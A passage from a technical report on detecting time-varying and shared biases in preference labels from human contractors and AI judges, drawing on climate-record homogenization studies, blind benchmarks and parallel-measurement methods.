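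Splitting a source makes its estimates less precise. With 400 pairs a week, C has 1,600 pairs in weeks 11–20 where the shorter response is better, so the standard error of its 42.5% is about 1.2 points. If a false break isolated a single week, that week would have 160 such pairs and a standard error of 3.9 points. The Bayesian model that pulls estimates towards the group's average limits this loss of precision. Misdating the break matters less. If the developer put it two weeks early, the later table would mix two normal weeks with ten biased ones and show 39% instead of 42.5%.

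Splitting every source at the date of a break is safer than splitting only the one the count flags. If C, D and E shifted, the count would flag A and B, and splitting only those two would leave the change averaged into the tables for C, D and E. Splitting all five lets the model compare every source before and after the break. It can then identify C, D and E as the sources that shifted if their new errors fall on different pairs, but not if one feature misleads all three.

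AI judges often change on a known date, when someone edits the prompt or switches to a new version of the model. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that such choices of prompt and model, including small changes of wording, could shift an AI system's labels by 12–85 percentage points. A developer should therefore treat the judge as a new annotator after every such change, rather than wait for a test to detect a break.

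A developer could also apply the methods in the reverse order, first using the bias term in Ferrara and colleagues' model to estimate each source's weekly bias towards length, then looking for breaks in the differences between sources. Unlike raw shares, these estimates would account for weeks when one source happened to receive pairs with better long responses. This would matter most for sources that label similar but not identical material, provided enough shared items connect them each week.

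## Testing the detection method before relying on it

A developer can measure how well a detection method works by changing some labels in a known way, running the method without access to the list of changes, and comparing its results with that list. Flags on real labels can't provide this measure because nobody knows which shifts those labels contain. Menne and Williams tested their pairwise algorithm on artificial climate records with planted shifts, and later climate studies made such tests blind and much larger.

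### A protocol for labels

The protocol below, constructed for this report, adapts the climate tests to the five-source example. In that example, sources A to E judge the same 400 pairs a week for 20 weeks, and each chooses the longer response 60% of the time.

Real labels are a good starting point because they keep the sources' actual patterns of disagreement, but they may already contain shifts. Shuffling the dates among prompts, while keeping each prompt's labels together, spreads any existing shift over the whole record. It also removes persistence from week to week, which makes the test a little too easy. *Benchmarking homogenization algorithms for monthly data* (Venema, Mestre and colleagues, 2012) found that the errors left in temperature trends varied about 15% less when the differences between simulated stations were purely random than when they imitated real ones.

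To plant an 8-point rise in C's share of "longer" choices, the developer changes a random fifth of C's "shorter" choices to "longer" from the chosen week on, since a fifth of 40% is 8%. In general, the fraction to change is $\Delta/(1-p)$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the shift and $p$ is the source's earlier share. When several sources shift, the developer can change different pairs in each source to imitate separate errors, or the same pairs to imitate a feature that misleads them all.

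A useful set of runs includes cases that the methods should fail:

| Planted shift | Neighbour comparison | Annotator model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any flag is a false alarm | Any flag is a false alarm |
| C, random week | Should name C | Should show a change in C's errors |
| C, D and E, same week, different pairs | Likely to name A and B | May identify C, D and E |
| C, D and E, same week, same pairs | Likely to name A and B | Likely to rate A and B as less accurate |
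| C, D and E in weeks 6, 11 and 16 | Should name each in turn | Should show each change |
| All five, same week, same pairs | Should find nothing | Likely to take the shift for the truth |

Each row needs shifts of several sizes and many repeats with new random choices. With 100 repeats, a hit rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If 100 runs with nothing planted produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

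One person should plant the shifts and keep a record of them, while another chooses the detection settings and submits the results before seeing that record. If a program does everything, fixing its settings in advance gives much the same protection.

The score should cover the detections and the error left in whatever the labels are for. Here that is the pooled share of choices for the longer response, with equal weight for each source. Suppose C rises by 8 points in week 11 and the developer adjusts the flagged source's later labels by the estimated amount:

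| Method's answer | Detection score | Error in the pooled share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | Miss | 1.6 points |
| C rose by 7 points in week 11 | Hit | 0.2 points |
| A fell by 8 points in week 11 | Wrong source | 3.2 points |
| C rose by 7 points in week 11, B by 5 in week 15 | Hit and false alarm | 0.2 points, then 0.8 from week 15 |

If the wrong source is named, the developer raises A's labels to match C's, which doubles the error. This would still count as a success if detection were scored only on dates. The dates need some tolerance, such as two weeks either way.

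### Scoring neighbour comparison and annotator models together

To score the two methods together, the developer has to turn the annotator model's error rates into dated flags like those from neighbour comparison. One way is to fit the model to successive blocks of weeks and record how much each source's tendency to choose the longer response changes between blocks, holding the mix of true labels fixed. If the change is large enough, the developer flags the source and the approximate date of the change.

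The developer should also compare methods at the same rate of false flags, because a method that raises more flags will usually find more real shifts. This means setting each method's threshold so that, say, 5% of the runs with nothing planted produce at least one false flag. Any difference in how many planted shifts the methods find then reflects the methods themselves, not how cautious their settings are.

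Both methods can also produce a corrected pooled share, so the developer can compare their final errors directly. Real labels allow only a limited comparison, because the key contains the labels from before planting, not a record of which responses were better. To score an annotator model's estimates of the true labels, the developer needs to simulate labels by generating the true label first and then adding each source's errors.

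### Why a good detection score can leave a bad estimate

The European project HOME ran a blind test that measured both detection and the error left after correction. Venema simulated temperature networks of 5, 9 or 15 stations over 100 years and planted an average of about five random breaks per station. In 30% of the networks, 30% of the stations also had a break at the same time. Only Venema knew the answers until participants had submitted 25 sets of corrected data, made with 13 algorithms.

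Venema and colleagues scored the temperature results on 15 networks. The trend errors below are in °C per century:

| Method | Breaks found | Break-free years wrongly flagged | Trend error, single stations | Trend error, network averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| PRODIGE | 35% | 2% | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Pairwise algorithm | 34% | Under 0.5% | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Climatol | 38% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
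| ACMANT | 50% | 3% | 0.63 | 0.66 |

ACMANT found more breaks than the other methods in the table and nearly halved the trend error at single stations, but its network averages were worse than the uncorrected ones. PRODIGE found far fewer breaks and halved the error in the network averages. Fifteen networks are too few to rank the methods precisely, but enough to show that the detection score predicted the final error poorly.

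Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so correcting only some of them can make the average less accurate. Suppose ten contractors supply equal numbers of labels, and bias raises the share of a given label by 5 points for four of them and lowers it by 5 points for four others, in different weeks. Once all eight have shifted, the pooled share is correct. A detector that finds only the four falls, and corrects them perfectly, has a 50% hit rate and no false alarms, but it leaves the pooled share 2 points too high. A developer who uses each contractor's labels separately would still benefit from those corrections.

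The size of a correction matters as well as its date. Climatol had good detection scores in HOME but strongly reduced the temperature trends, a fault that scoring only the detected dates would not have revealed. Its developer traced this mainly to how it calculated averages for incomplete records, and a later version no longer had the problem.

The small percentages of wrongly flagged years are also misleading. A century-long record with five breaks has about 95 years without one, so ACMANT's rates imply roughly 2.5 hits and 2.9 false alarms per record. Some of the false alarms were probably real breaks dated to the wrong year, since the scoring compared results year by year. Labels have the same problem, because most source-weeks contain no shift. The share of flags that are false is therefore more informative than the share of source-weeks without a shift that the method flags.

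The results after the deadline show why blinding matters. A revised ACMANT reduced the error in network averages from 0.66 to 0.19, which would have been the best score. But its developer had seen the answers and optimized the method on the same data, so Venema and colleagues caution that it might not do as well on real records. A developer who adjusts a label detector after seeing the answers should test it on a new set of planted shifts before reporting its score.

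Users' skill with the software also affected the results. Some first-time users got much worse results than the developers did with the same algorithms. The people who will use the procedure should therefore carry out all of it in the test.

### When most sources shift in the same direction

Random shifts partly cancel out, so shifts that mostly go in one direction are a harder test. Williams, Menne and Thorne (2012), in *Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures*, ran this test on eight artificial versions of the US weather station network, built from climate model output. Thorne added the shifts, and Williams and Menne, who developed the algorithm being tested, learned what they were only after running it.

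The pairwise algorithm has 17 settings that its developers had to choose by judgement. These include how many neighbours to use, how strict the break test should be, and how many comparisons must show a break before the algorithm attributes it to a station. The team ran the algorithm on all eight networks with the standard settings and with 100 random combinations of reasonable values.

In the network with no planted breaks, none of the versions moved the national trend away from its true value. In four other networks, 70% of stations had a shift during a seven-year period in the 1980s. These shifts averaged 0.35 °C in the same direction, and the networks also had many other breaks. Every version moved the trend in these networks towards its true value. For one of the four networks, the paper reports that the standard settings removed more than 95% of the error.

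The hardest network had about ten breaks per station, mostly small, and 60% of them tended to go in one direction. The algorithm removed only part of the bias here. Williams and colleagues give two likely reasons. The breaks the algorithm misses tend to share the same direction, so their effects add up, and undetected breaks in neighbouring stations distort the estimated sizes of the breaks it does find. A developer who corrects labels for a widespread bias towards longer responses will probably also remove too little of it.

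The Spanish project MULTITEST compared the pairwise algorithm with other automatic methods. In *Homogenization of monthly series of temperature and precipitation*, Guijarro, López and colleagues gave every method the same artificial records and repeated each test 100 times. If a method crashed or returned nothing, they generally scored the uncorrected records as its output. This rule is also sensible for testing methods on labels, because leaving out failures would make a method that fails on difficult data look better than it is.

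When the breaks were random and varied in size and seasonal pattern, ACMANT cut the typical monthly error in one set of ten-station networks from 0.82 °C to 0.28 °C, Climatol cut it to 0.34 °C and the pairwise algorithm to 0.45 °C. The ranking changed when the team planted shifts in the same direction across stations within a period of up to ten years. Most methods still did well when these shifts affected 40% of the stations, but at 70% or more, the pairwise algorithm and HOMER, which also compares pairs, did better than the methods that rely on a combined reference.

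Comparing pairs probably still worked because the shifts were staggered, as in the US switch to electronic thermometers. The protocol therefore plants both staggered and simultaneous shifts.

Methods can miss shifts even when they are staggered. In another MULTITEST experiment, 36 of 40 stations had upward shifts concentrated around 1975, and every method treated the resulting rise as part of the climate. The best method therefore depends on the kind of shifts planted in the test. A developer who expects several contractors to adopt the same new instructions should give more weight to runs with clustered shifts than to runs with random ones.

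### Breaks that come and go

Artificial records can lack difficulties found in real ones because nobody thought to include them. *Evaluation of the Homogenization Adjustments Applied to European Temperature Records* (O'Neill et al., 2022) examined how the pairwise algorithm behaved in routine use. NOAA reruns the algorithm almost daily on its global archive. Between 2011 and 2021, O'Neill and colleagues saved 3,689 of the resulting datasets and compared the breaks the algorithm found at European stations whose histories they had collected.

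For the archive's current version, with 847 stations in 24 countries, the breaks returned as follows:

| Share of runs in which a break appeared | Share of all the breaks found |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | 64% |
| More than 25%, up to 75% | 20% |
| More than 75% | 16% |

Only 19% of the breaks fell within a year of a documented event at the station, and 67% had no such event within three years. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that many of the corrections may have been spurious.

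The instability is real, but the table makes a typical run look less stable than it is, because it counts each break once, no matter how many runs it appeared in. If a station has two breaks that appear in every run and eight that each appear in 10% of runs, eight of its ten breaks are rare. But an average run contains 2.8 breaks, including the two that appear in every run.

Small changes in the date assigned to a break add to the effect. At Cheb in the Czech Republic, the algorithm found 18 different breaks over 1,770 runs. Two appeared in every run, and one of those matched a documented change of instrument. In 77% of runs, the algorithm also found a small warm shift in November 2012, June 2013 or August 2013. These may well be one shift with an uncertain date, but the study counted them as separate, less consistent breaks.

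The weak match with station histories is also hard to interpret, because many real changes go unrecorded and some matches happen by chance. Comparing breaks that appear in many runs with those that appear in few is more informative. In the current version, 28% of the breaks that appeared in more than 95% of runs fell within a year of a documented event, compared with 14% of those that appeared in 5% of runs or fewer. The older version of the archive showed no clear difference. Appearing in many runs therefore seems to be some, but not strong, evidence that a break is real.

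The reruns used the same settings, but NOAA was updating the data, which could also change a station's neighbours. O'Neill and colleagues could not fully explain why the results varied so much. Thresholds probably contributed, since a small change in the data can move a borderline break above or below the threshold.

### A reference network built for the purpose

The best answer to this criticism is a test published six years earlier. NOAA began building the US Climate Reference Network in 2001, partly in response to criticism of its older stations. The network's 114 stations in the contiguous United States are at rural sites away from direct urban influence, and each has three calibrated temperature sensors, so their records should need no correction.

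Hausfather, Cowtan, Menne and Williams (2016), in *Evaluating the impact of U.S. Historical Climatology Network homogenization*, used the reference stations to check the pairwise algorithm on older stations from 2004 to 2015. They first reran the algorithm without the reference stations, so that these could not influence the corrections. They then compared 651 pairs, each with an older station and a reference station within 100 miles of each other.

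Correction brought the older stations' trends much closer to those of their reference neighbours. It also reduced the variation among the older stations' trends to about the level found within the reference network. This is evidence that correction improved the data from individual stations, not just the average across many stations.

The national average could not settle the matter, because the corrections barely changed it in those years. For minimum and mean temperatures, both the raw and the corrected averages were close to the reference network's. For maximum temperatures, both rose more slowly than the reference network's, and correction closed only a little of the gap. Because the gap was widespread, Hausfather and colleagues suspected the older stations' instruments. If most of those instruments had the same fault, comparing the stations with one another would not have revealed it.

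The two studies are compatible. A break near the threshold may be detected in some runs and not others, but it is usually small, so including or omitting it changes the record little. Large breaks are detected more consistently and account for more of the improvement. The studies also covered different conditions. The American stations are close together and have recorded histories, while NOAA corrected the European ones without using station histories. Hausfather and colleagues' test doesn't show that any particular correction was right, and O'Neill and colleagues' doesn't show that the corrected records were worse than the raw ones.

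Which study matters more for labels depends on the decision. Someone who pools labels from 50 annotators can tolerate some unstable flags, provided the errors aren't all in the same direction. But a decision to drop a contractor relies on a single flag, so whoever makes it needs to know whether the contractor would be flagged again if the test were repeated later.

### Rerun with altered settings

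A developer should therefore run the detector many times with different reasonable settings, and report how often each flag returns. For source C, this could mean three thresholds (1%, 5% and 10%), three definitions of a longer response (at least 1.25, 1.5 or 2 times as many words), weekly or fortnightly readings, and either all four neighbours or any three of them. That makes $3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 90$ runs. The report might then look like this:

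| Flag | Runs in which it returns | Source named when it returns | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 11 | 88 of 90 | C in all 88 | 7 to 9 points |
| Week 15 | 81 of 90 | B in 46, D in 35 | 4 to 6 points |
| Week 18 | 17 of 90 | E in all 17 | 2 to 5 points |

The first flag is stable. The second probably marks a real change, but the data don't show who changed. The third depends on the settings and is at most a reason to collect more shared labels. Dates within two weeks of each other should count as the same flag. Otherwise, one uncertain date will look like several unstable ones, as happened at Cheb.

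The final quantity needs the same treatment. Williams and colleagues also ran their 101 versions on the real US data. These are the trends, in °C per decade:

| Record | Uncorrected | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum temperature, 1979–2010 | 0.106 | 0.154 | 0.237 | 0.296 |
| Minimum temperature, 1900–2010 | 0.047 | 0.003 | 0.059 | 0.085 |

Every version raised the trend in maximum temperatures, so the settings affect the size of that correction but not its direction. For minimum temperatures, some versions raised the trend and others lowered it. Running only the standard settings would not have shown this difference.

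The developer can use the planted tests to learn how far to trust a return rate. They run the same 90 settings on the planted data and check how many of the flags that return in at least 80% of the settings match a planted shift. If 184 out of 200 do, a flag that returns that often on the real labels has roughly a 92% chance of being right, provided the planted shifts resemble the real ones in size, number and timing.

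This last condition matters because the method can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. When C, D and E shift together, for example, it will wrongly flag A and B in nearly every run.

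## Bias that all label sources share

Comparing label sources can't reveal a bias that all of them share, because adding the same constant to every source's bias doesn't change the differences between them. How often each source chooses a given kind of response doesn't reveal it either. If five contractors all choose the longer response 68% of the time, the longer response may be better in 68% of pairs, or it may be better in only 60%, with all five choosing it 8 percentage points too often. Buying more labels can't distinguish these cases, because both produce the same data.

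An annotator model can separate the two cases only by assuming that annotators err independently, which is doubtful for a bias towards an attribute.

### What preference votes can determine

Ferrara and colleagues prove a version of this limit for preference labels. Their model adds annotator $k$'s bias towards an attribute, $\theta_k$, to the gap between two responses' quality scores, so the log-odds of preferring response 1 are

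$$r_1 - r_2 + \theta_k d$$

where $d$ is 1 if only response 1 has the attribute, −1 if only response 2 has it, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose we add a constant $c$ to the score of every response that has the attribute and subtract $c$ from every annotator's bias. If only response 1 has the attribute, the log-odds become $(r_1 + c) - r_2 + (\theta_k - c)$, which equals the original $r_1 - r_2 + \theta_k$. The changes also cancel if only response 2 has it. If both responses have it, the score gap stays the same and the bias doesn't enter the log-odds. Every vote is as likely as before, so we can't tell from the votes whether the attribute makes responses better or all the annotators merely favour it.

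Suppose annotators A and B judge many pairs that are alike except that one response is longer. A chooses the longer one 82% of the time (log-odds of 1.5) and B 62% of the time (log-odds of 0.5). Each row below explains these votes perfectly:

| True value of the extra length | A's bias | B's bias | A's log-odds | B's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
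| 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, both annotators overvalue length. In the last row, A is unbiased and B undervalues length. A's bias exceeds B's by 1.0 in every row, and we can learn only this difference from the votes.

The theorem also shows that the biases are determined up to this constant, provided shared comparisons connect the annotators. Two solutions that fit the votes equally well must give the same log-odds for every judged pair. So if the second solution has a larger score gap in a pair where only one response has the attribute, the bias of everyone who judged that pair must be smaller by the same amount. If one of them shares another such pair with a third annotator, the third annotator's bias must also be smaller by that amount, and so on through the shared pairs. If the annotators form separate groups with no such pairs in common,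 each group has its own unknown constant. An annotator who always chose the response with the attribute is a special case, because no finite bias fits those votes best.

The choice of constant strongly affects the trained model. Moving $c$ from the shared bias into the quality scores multiplies the model's odds of giving a response with the attribute, rather than the same response without it, by $e^{c/\lambda}$. $\lambda$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the value in Ferrara and colleagues' experiments, going down one row in the table multiplies those odds by $e^{5}$, or about 148.

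### When a whole network changes

From the late nineteenth century, weather services moved their thermometers from shelters such as open stands, sheds and brackets on shaded walls into Stevenson screens, which are white boxes with slatted sides that keep out the sun. Wallis, Osborn and colleagues (2024) explain in *Quantifying exposure biases in early instrumental land surface air temperature observations* that comparing neighbouring stations is a poor way to detect this change, because stations in the same region tended to switch at almost the same time, often without recording it.

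How easily a bias can be detected in a network of weather stations depends as much on how it spreads as on how many stations it reaches. *What does statistical homogenization tell us about the underestimated global warming* (Venema, 2020) compares several cases. When a few stations move from cities to airports, each shows a large jump that its neighbours don't, so the jumps are easy to find. Many American observers switched from afternoon to morning readings, but they did so over several decades, so most of a station's neighbours didn't switch at about the same time. Homogenization gives the same national trend with or without NOAA's special correction for this change. New shelters and automatic instruments are among the hardest changes to detect, because they cause small shifts at most stations within a few decades or even years.

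Even when homogenization detects a widespread bias, it usually removes only part of it. Venema describes simulations in which he and Lindau added an average false trend of 0.873 °C per century to whole networks. When they knew the exact date of every break, correction removed nearly all of the false trend. When the dates were typically off by a year, 11% of it remained, and when they were off by two years, 21% did. In another test, homogenization corrected a clear bias in Switzerland's dense network, but it no longer did so once researchers had thinned the network to the density of Peru's.

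A label buyer can often choose how to roll out a change. If the buyer gives new instructions to one contractor at a time, a few weeks apart, it can measure the effect on each contractor by comparing it with others whose instructions did not change that week. The drawback is several weeks of labels made to mixed standards.

### Running the old and new methods side by side

Climate scientists measure the effect of a network-wide instrument change by running the old and new instruments together at the same place. In Adelaide, Australia, observers read thermometers in an older, open Glaisher stand and in a Stevenson screen every day from 1887 to 1947. *The world's longest known parallel temperature dataset* (Ashcroft, Trewin and colleagues, 2021) reports that, averaged over a year, the daily maximum was usually 0.4–1.0 °C higher in the Glaisher stand. The gap was 0.8–0.9 °C in summer and negligible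 in winter, so an overlap of one winter would have missed it. The World Meteorological Organization recommends at least a year of overlap when a station changes instruments, and preferably two.

The parallel record also had breaks. The difference in maximum temperatures between the Stevenson screen and the stand shifted around 1892, 1901 and 1925 for unknown reasons. The difference in minimum temperatures shifted in 1938, when observers changed the hours that counted as a day for the screen but not the stand.

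An overlap measures how much two methods differ, but not which one is right. To judge that, Charles Todd, who set up the Adelaide comparison, treated readings from a third instrument as the true temperature. This was a sling thermometer, which the observer whirls through the air. He found that the Stevenson screen's readings were closer to it than the Glaisher stand's. The sling thermometer had the same role as an anchor for labels.

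Few stations have such an overlap, so Wallis and colleagues collected 54 parallel series and modelled how the bias depended on the type of shelter and on conditions such as sunlight. They then applied the models to 1,960 stations. The bias was close to zero for many thermometers mounted on walls, but thermometers in some freestanding shelters read up to 0.78 °C warmer over the year than those in a Stevenson screen. A single average correction would therefore have been wrong for many stations. Some countries now keep stations partly for such comparisons. *Using parallel measurements from German climate reference stations to analyze the homogeneity* (Hannak, Kaspar and Imbery, 2016) uses Germany's stations to study the move from traditional to automatic instruments.

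#### Double labelling

The equivalent for labels is to have annotators judge the same items under the old and new instructions. People can't forget instructions they have read, so splitting each contractor's annotators at random is better than asking everyone to use both sets. One half stays on the old instructions for a few weeks, and one person from each half judges each pair in the sample.

Suppose the sample has 1,000 pairs, and annotators choose the longer response in 60% of them under the old instructions and 66% under the new ones. If the two halves disagree on 30% of pairs, the 6-point difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Individual habits add to this error if each half has only a few people. Suppose also that the share of longer responses chosen across all contractors rises from 60% to 69% after the switch. The instructions account for about 6 of the 9 points. The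 other 3 may come from better long responses or another shared cause, but 3 points is also within the margin of error.

The Adelaide summers show why the choice of sample matters. If the new instructions change judgements of essays by 10 points but don't change judgements of code, a sample made up mostly of code will understate the effect on a project made up mostly of essays. The sample should include every kind of prompt in its usual proportion, or the developer should estimate the effect separately for each kind. Measuring the effect at one contractor and applying the result to the rest is unsafe because they may not all have followed the old instructions in the same way, just as one correction would not have suited every thermometer shelter.

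If the switch has already happened, annotators can relabel stored items under the new instructions. Any difference between the old and new labels then combines the effect of the instructions with the effects of anything else that has changed since the first labeling, such as staff turnover.

### What disagreement can prove without any anchor

If an item has a right answer, two sources that disagree on it can't both be right. So if two annotators choose between two responses and disagree on 30% of pairs, their error rates add up to at least 30%, and at least one of them is wrong on 15% of pairs or more. This holds whether or not their errors are independent. But it doesn't show which annotator is worse, and if both are also wrong on some of the pairs where they agree, their error rates add up to more than 30%.

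*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to judges who choose among more than two options. The user sets a standard, such as being right on more than 70% of the items with each true label. A program then checks whether all the judges could meet that standard under each possible split of the items among the true labels. If no split allows it, at least one judge must fall short, provided a correct answer key exists for the test.

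The example uses 25 pairs of AI responses from MT-Bench, a benchmark for AI judges. Two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's creators, marked each pair as a win for response a, a win for response b, or a tie. The right-hand columns show how well they could have done if the correct key had 6 wins for a, 15 for b and 4 ties:

| Verdict | Times the creators gave it | Times GPT-4 gave it | Number in this possible key | Creators right, at most | GPT-4 right, at most |
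|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Response b | 10 | 18 | 15 | 10 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Tie | 10 | 3 | 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Both graders could thus have been right on at least two-thirds of the items with each true label, but they could not both have exceeded two-thirds on every label. If they had, the key could contain at most five wins for a, because GPT-4 gave only four such verdicts. It could contain at most 14 wins for b, because the creators gave only ten such verdicts, and at most four ties. Those limits add up to 23 items, but the test has 25.

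Corrada-Emmanuel reports a lower limit, with the alarm sounding for any standard above 46%. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) reports an alarm at 50%. The key in the table contradicts both figures. The key also fits the item-by-item counts in *No-Knowledge Alarms*, although that paper attributes the two sets of verdicts to the opposite graders. The method is sound, but in this example it proves less than the papers report.

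GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the ties when judged against the majority of human experts, so the true failure was much larger than the alarm could be used to prove.

This kind of alarm never sounds when judges agree, because judges who give identical verdicts could all be right. Shared bias doesn't raise disagreement and may lower it. In the example with five contractors, a bias that shifted all of them by 8 points on the same pairs would leave their disagreements unchanged. A developer can add the answer key as another judge, which may reveal conflicts between the key and the others, but it won't reveal mistakes they all share.

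### Fixing the level with an anchor

An anchor supplies the constant that comparisons between sources leave undetermined. Only one source needs to be anchored, because those comparisons already fix the biases of the others relative to it. If a trusted sample shows that annotator B has no bias towards length, only the second row of the table for A and B remains possible, so A's bias is 1.0 and the extra length is worth 0.5. Any error in the anchor carries over in full to the bias estimate for every source. An anchor can also go out of date, because all the sources may shift together after the developer uses it.

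#### A small trusted sample

The most direct way to measure a shared bias is to have people whose judgement the developer has reason to trust label a random sample of the items. The average difference between their labels and the ordinary labels on those items estimates the bias. If the two sets of labels disagree on 30% of pairs, estimating an 8-point bias with a standard error of 4 points takes about 180 trusted labels, and a standard error of 2 points takes about 730. The number of trusted labels required depends on the precision the developer needs, not on how many ordinary labels there are.

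Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, use such a sample during training. They assume a few trusted human labels and many cheap ones from an AI "teacher", which also labels the trusted items. At each training step, they calculate how three sets of labels would change the model: the trusted labels ($g_1$), the teacher's labels on the same items ($g_2$) and the teacher's labels on a larger set of other items ($g_3$). The actual change combines all three:

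$$a\,g_1 + (1-a-b)\,g_2 + b\,g_3$$

On average, this leaves a share $1-a$ of the teacher's bias in place, whatever the value of $b$. Earlier methods set $a = 1$, which removes the bias but depends heavily on a few trusted labels and is therefore noisy. ABC-Align accepts some bias in return for less noise. When the teacher has labelled a very large number of items, the best choice is

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

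where $B$ is the size of the teacher's bias, $n$ is the number of trusted labels in the step and $S$ measures the noise in those labels that the teacher's labels can't cancel. Take $B^2 = 0.04$ and $S = 1$:

| Trusted labels per step | Best $a$ | Share of the teacher's bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 400 | 0.94 | 6% |

The method is thus designed to minimize total error, which doesn't necessarily remove the bias. A developer who wants to remove a particular bias can set $a$ to 1 or buy more trusted labels.

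Most of the tests simulated a bad teacher by reversing labels at random, which says little about systematic bias. One test used real teachers, most of them small reward models. Frankel and colleagues describe the teachers' disagreements with people as concentrated on styles of response, such as wordiness and formatting. Five percent of the labels were trusted. The last four columns give the trained reward model's accuracy in predicting human choices on pairs it had not seen:

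| Teacher | Agreement with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Earlier method ($a = 1$) | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained model | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best with every teacher. When the teacher was poor, simply pooling its labels with the trusted ones did worse than using the trusted ones alone. However, an untrained teacher's labels contain no information about human preferences, yet adding them raised accuracy from 66% to 71%. The second-best teacher also gave a better result than the best one. Differences of a few points may therefore reflect chance or a side effect of the weighting.

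All these accuracies are measured against human labels. If the people who supply the trusted sample favour length as much as other labellers do, the correction will preserve that bias and the test will count it as correct. The trusted labellers must therefore differ from the ordinary ones in whatever causes the bias. More time per item, training about the attribute or a chance to check facts may help, but a higher fee for the same quick judgement probably won't. Ferrara and colleagues note that a few votes from annotators known to be unbiased would determine the open constant in their model, but they leave testing this to future work.

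#### Items with planted answers

A developer can construct response pairs with a known right answer instead of finding someone who knows it. The developer takes a correct response, introduces a factual error into a copy, and pads one of the two versions to make it longer. The instructions determine which version should win, and annotators receive these pairs mixed in with ordinary ones.

Suppose annotators wrongly choose the flawed version in 25 of 100 pairs where it is longer, and in 10 of 100 where it is shorter. Their error rate is then 15 percentage points higher when the flawed version is longer, with a standard error of about 5 points. Carelessness would raise both error rates, so the gap between them is evidence of a bias toward longer versions. This comparison can reveal the bias even if every label source shares it.

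The estimate applies to ordinary items only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Obvious errors will make annotators look unbiased, because length sways them most when quality is hard to judge. Annotators may also recognize planted items and take more care with them. Writing good planted items takes expert time, and no one can plant a kind of error they wouldn't notice themselves.

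#### Pairs that differ only in the attribute

If two responses differ only in the attribute, the rest of their quality cancels out in the comparison. The votes then reflect the attribute's true value plus the annotator's bias, as in the table for A and B. To separate that value from the bias, the developer has to decide what the attribute is worth.

Bias is easy to identify for some attributes. If two answers differ only in the signer's name, any preference between them is bias, because the name should have no value. Padding that repeats earlier content should have zero or negative value, so A's bias is at least 1.5 and B's is at least 0.5. But if the longer response adds a useful example, its extra length has some value, and we can't determine from the pair how much.

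Such pairs are easy to produce when a program can make the change, as with names or bold text. Changing the tone, or how much a response agrees with the user, requires rewriting, which can alter other qualities too. Annotators may also notice the changed attribute more than they would in ordinary labeling.

A developer can apply a similar judgement to the trained model's output, for example by requiring that it sign with men's and women's names equally often. Ferrara and colleagues brought a biased model close to this target by briefly training it further on its own responses, without new labels. Length has no such obvious target, and even where one exists, it doesn't show how biased the annotators were.

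#### Outcomes that become known later

Some labels can be checked against later results. An annotator may judge which of two programs is better before anyone runs them, or which of two forecasts is more plausible before the event. Suppose annotators prefer the longer program in 60% of 400 pairs, but it performs better in later tests in 52% of them. The annotators then favour longer programs by 8 percentage points relative to the tests.

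Checking labels against outcomes assumes that the outcome measures what the labels were supposed to measure. A program can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain, in which case annotators who reject it may be right. A developer who uses only the preferred response also never learns how the other would have done, so both need testing, at least for a random sample of comparisons. Outcomes may also arrive too late to affect the training run, and many judgements, such as which reply is kinder, never get an outcome to check against.

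A later human reaction is a weaker check on labels than a physical or computed result. If users rate flattering answers highly, their satisfaction a month later may reflect the same bias.

### Are AI judges independent neighbours?

AI judges cost little to run and can label every item, so their labels can be compared with those from human sources across a whole dataset. Whether that comparison can detect a bias depends on which bias it is.

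An AI judge can be a good comparison source for finding a shift that all contractors share on a particular date. If the developer keeps the model version and the prompt fixed, the judge's standard can't change when every contractor receives new instructions. In the five-source example, suppose all five contractors rise by 8 points in week 11 and the AI judge doesn't. Comparisons among the contractors show no break, but all five comparisons with the judge do. The counting rule would wrongly identify the judge as the source that changed, since it appears in every break, but the developer knows that the judge stayed the same. New material could produce the same pattern if people and the judge respond to it differently, for example when responses from a new AI model arrive that week. Having the judge and the contractors relabel some older items would help rule this out.

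An AI judge is much weaker evidence when the bias is constant, because many judges were trained on human preference labels, or learned from other models that were, and may have acquired the same biases. Frankel and colleagues note that AI judges often favour wordy and sycophantic answers. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiments, the judge was a reward model whose scores averaged 4.9 for answers averaging 310 tokens, 6.1 for answers of about 345 tokens and 6.5 for answers of 378 tokens. These answers came from differently trained models, and the longer ones may have been better, but this judge could not be used to check for human annotators' preference for length.

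However, AI judges' biases can differ from people's. The reward model that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured attributes that people, on average, slightly disfavoured. A gap between human and AI labels may therefore mean only that the AI is more biased, and labels that agree may share the same bias. Adding more AI judges helps little when their errors overlap, as with the nine judges that were equivalent to about two independent ones.

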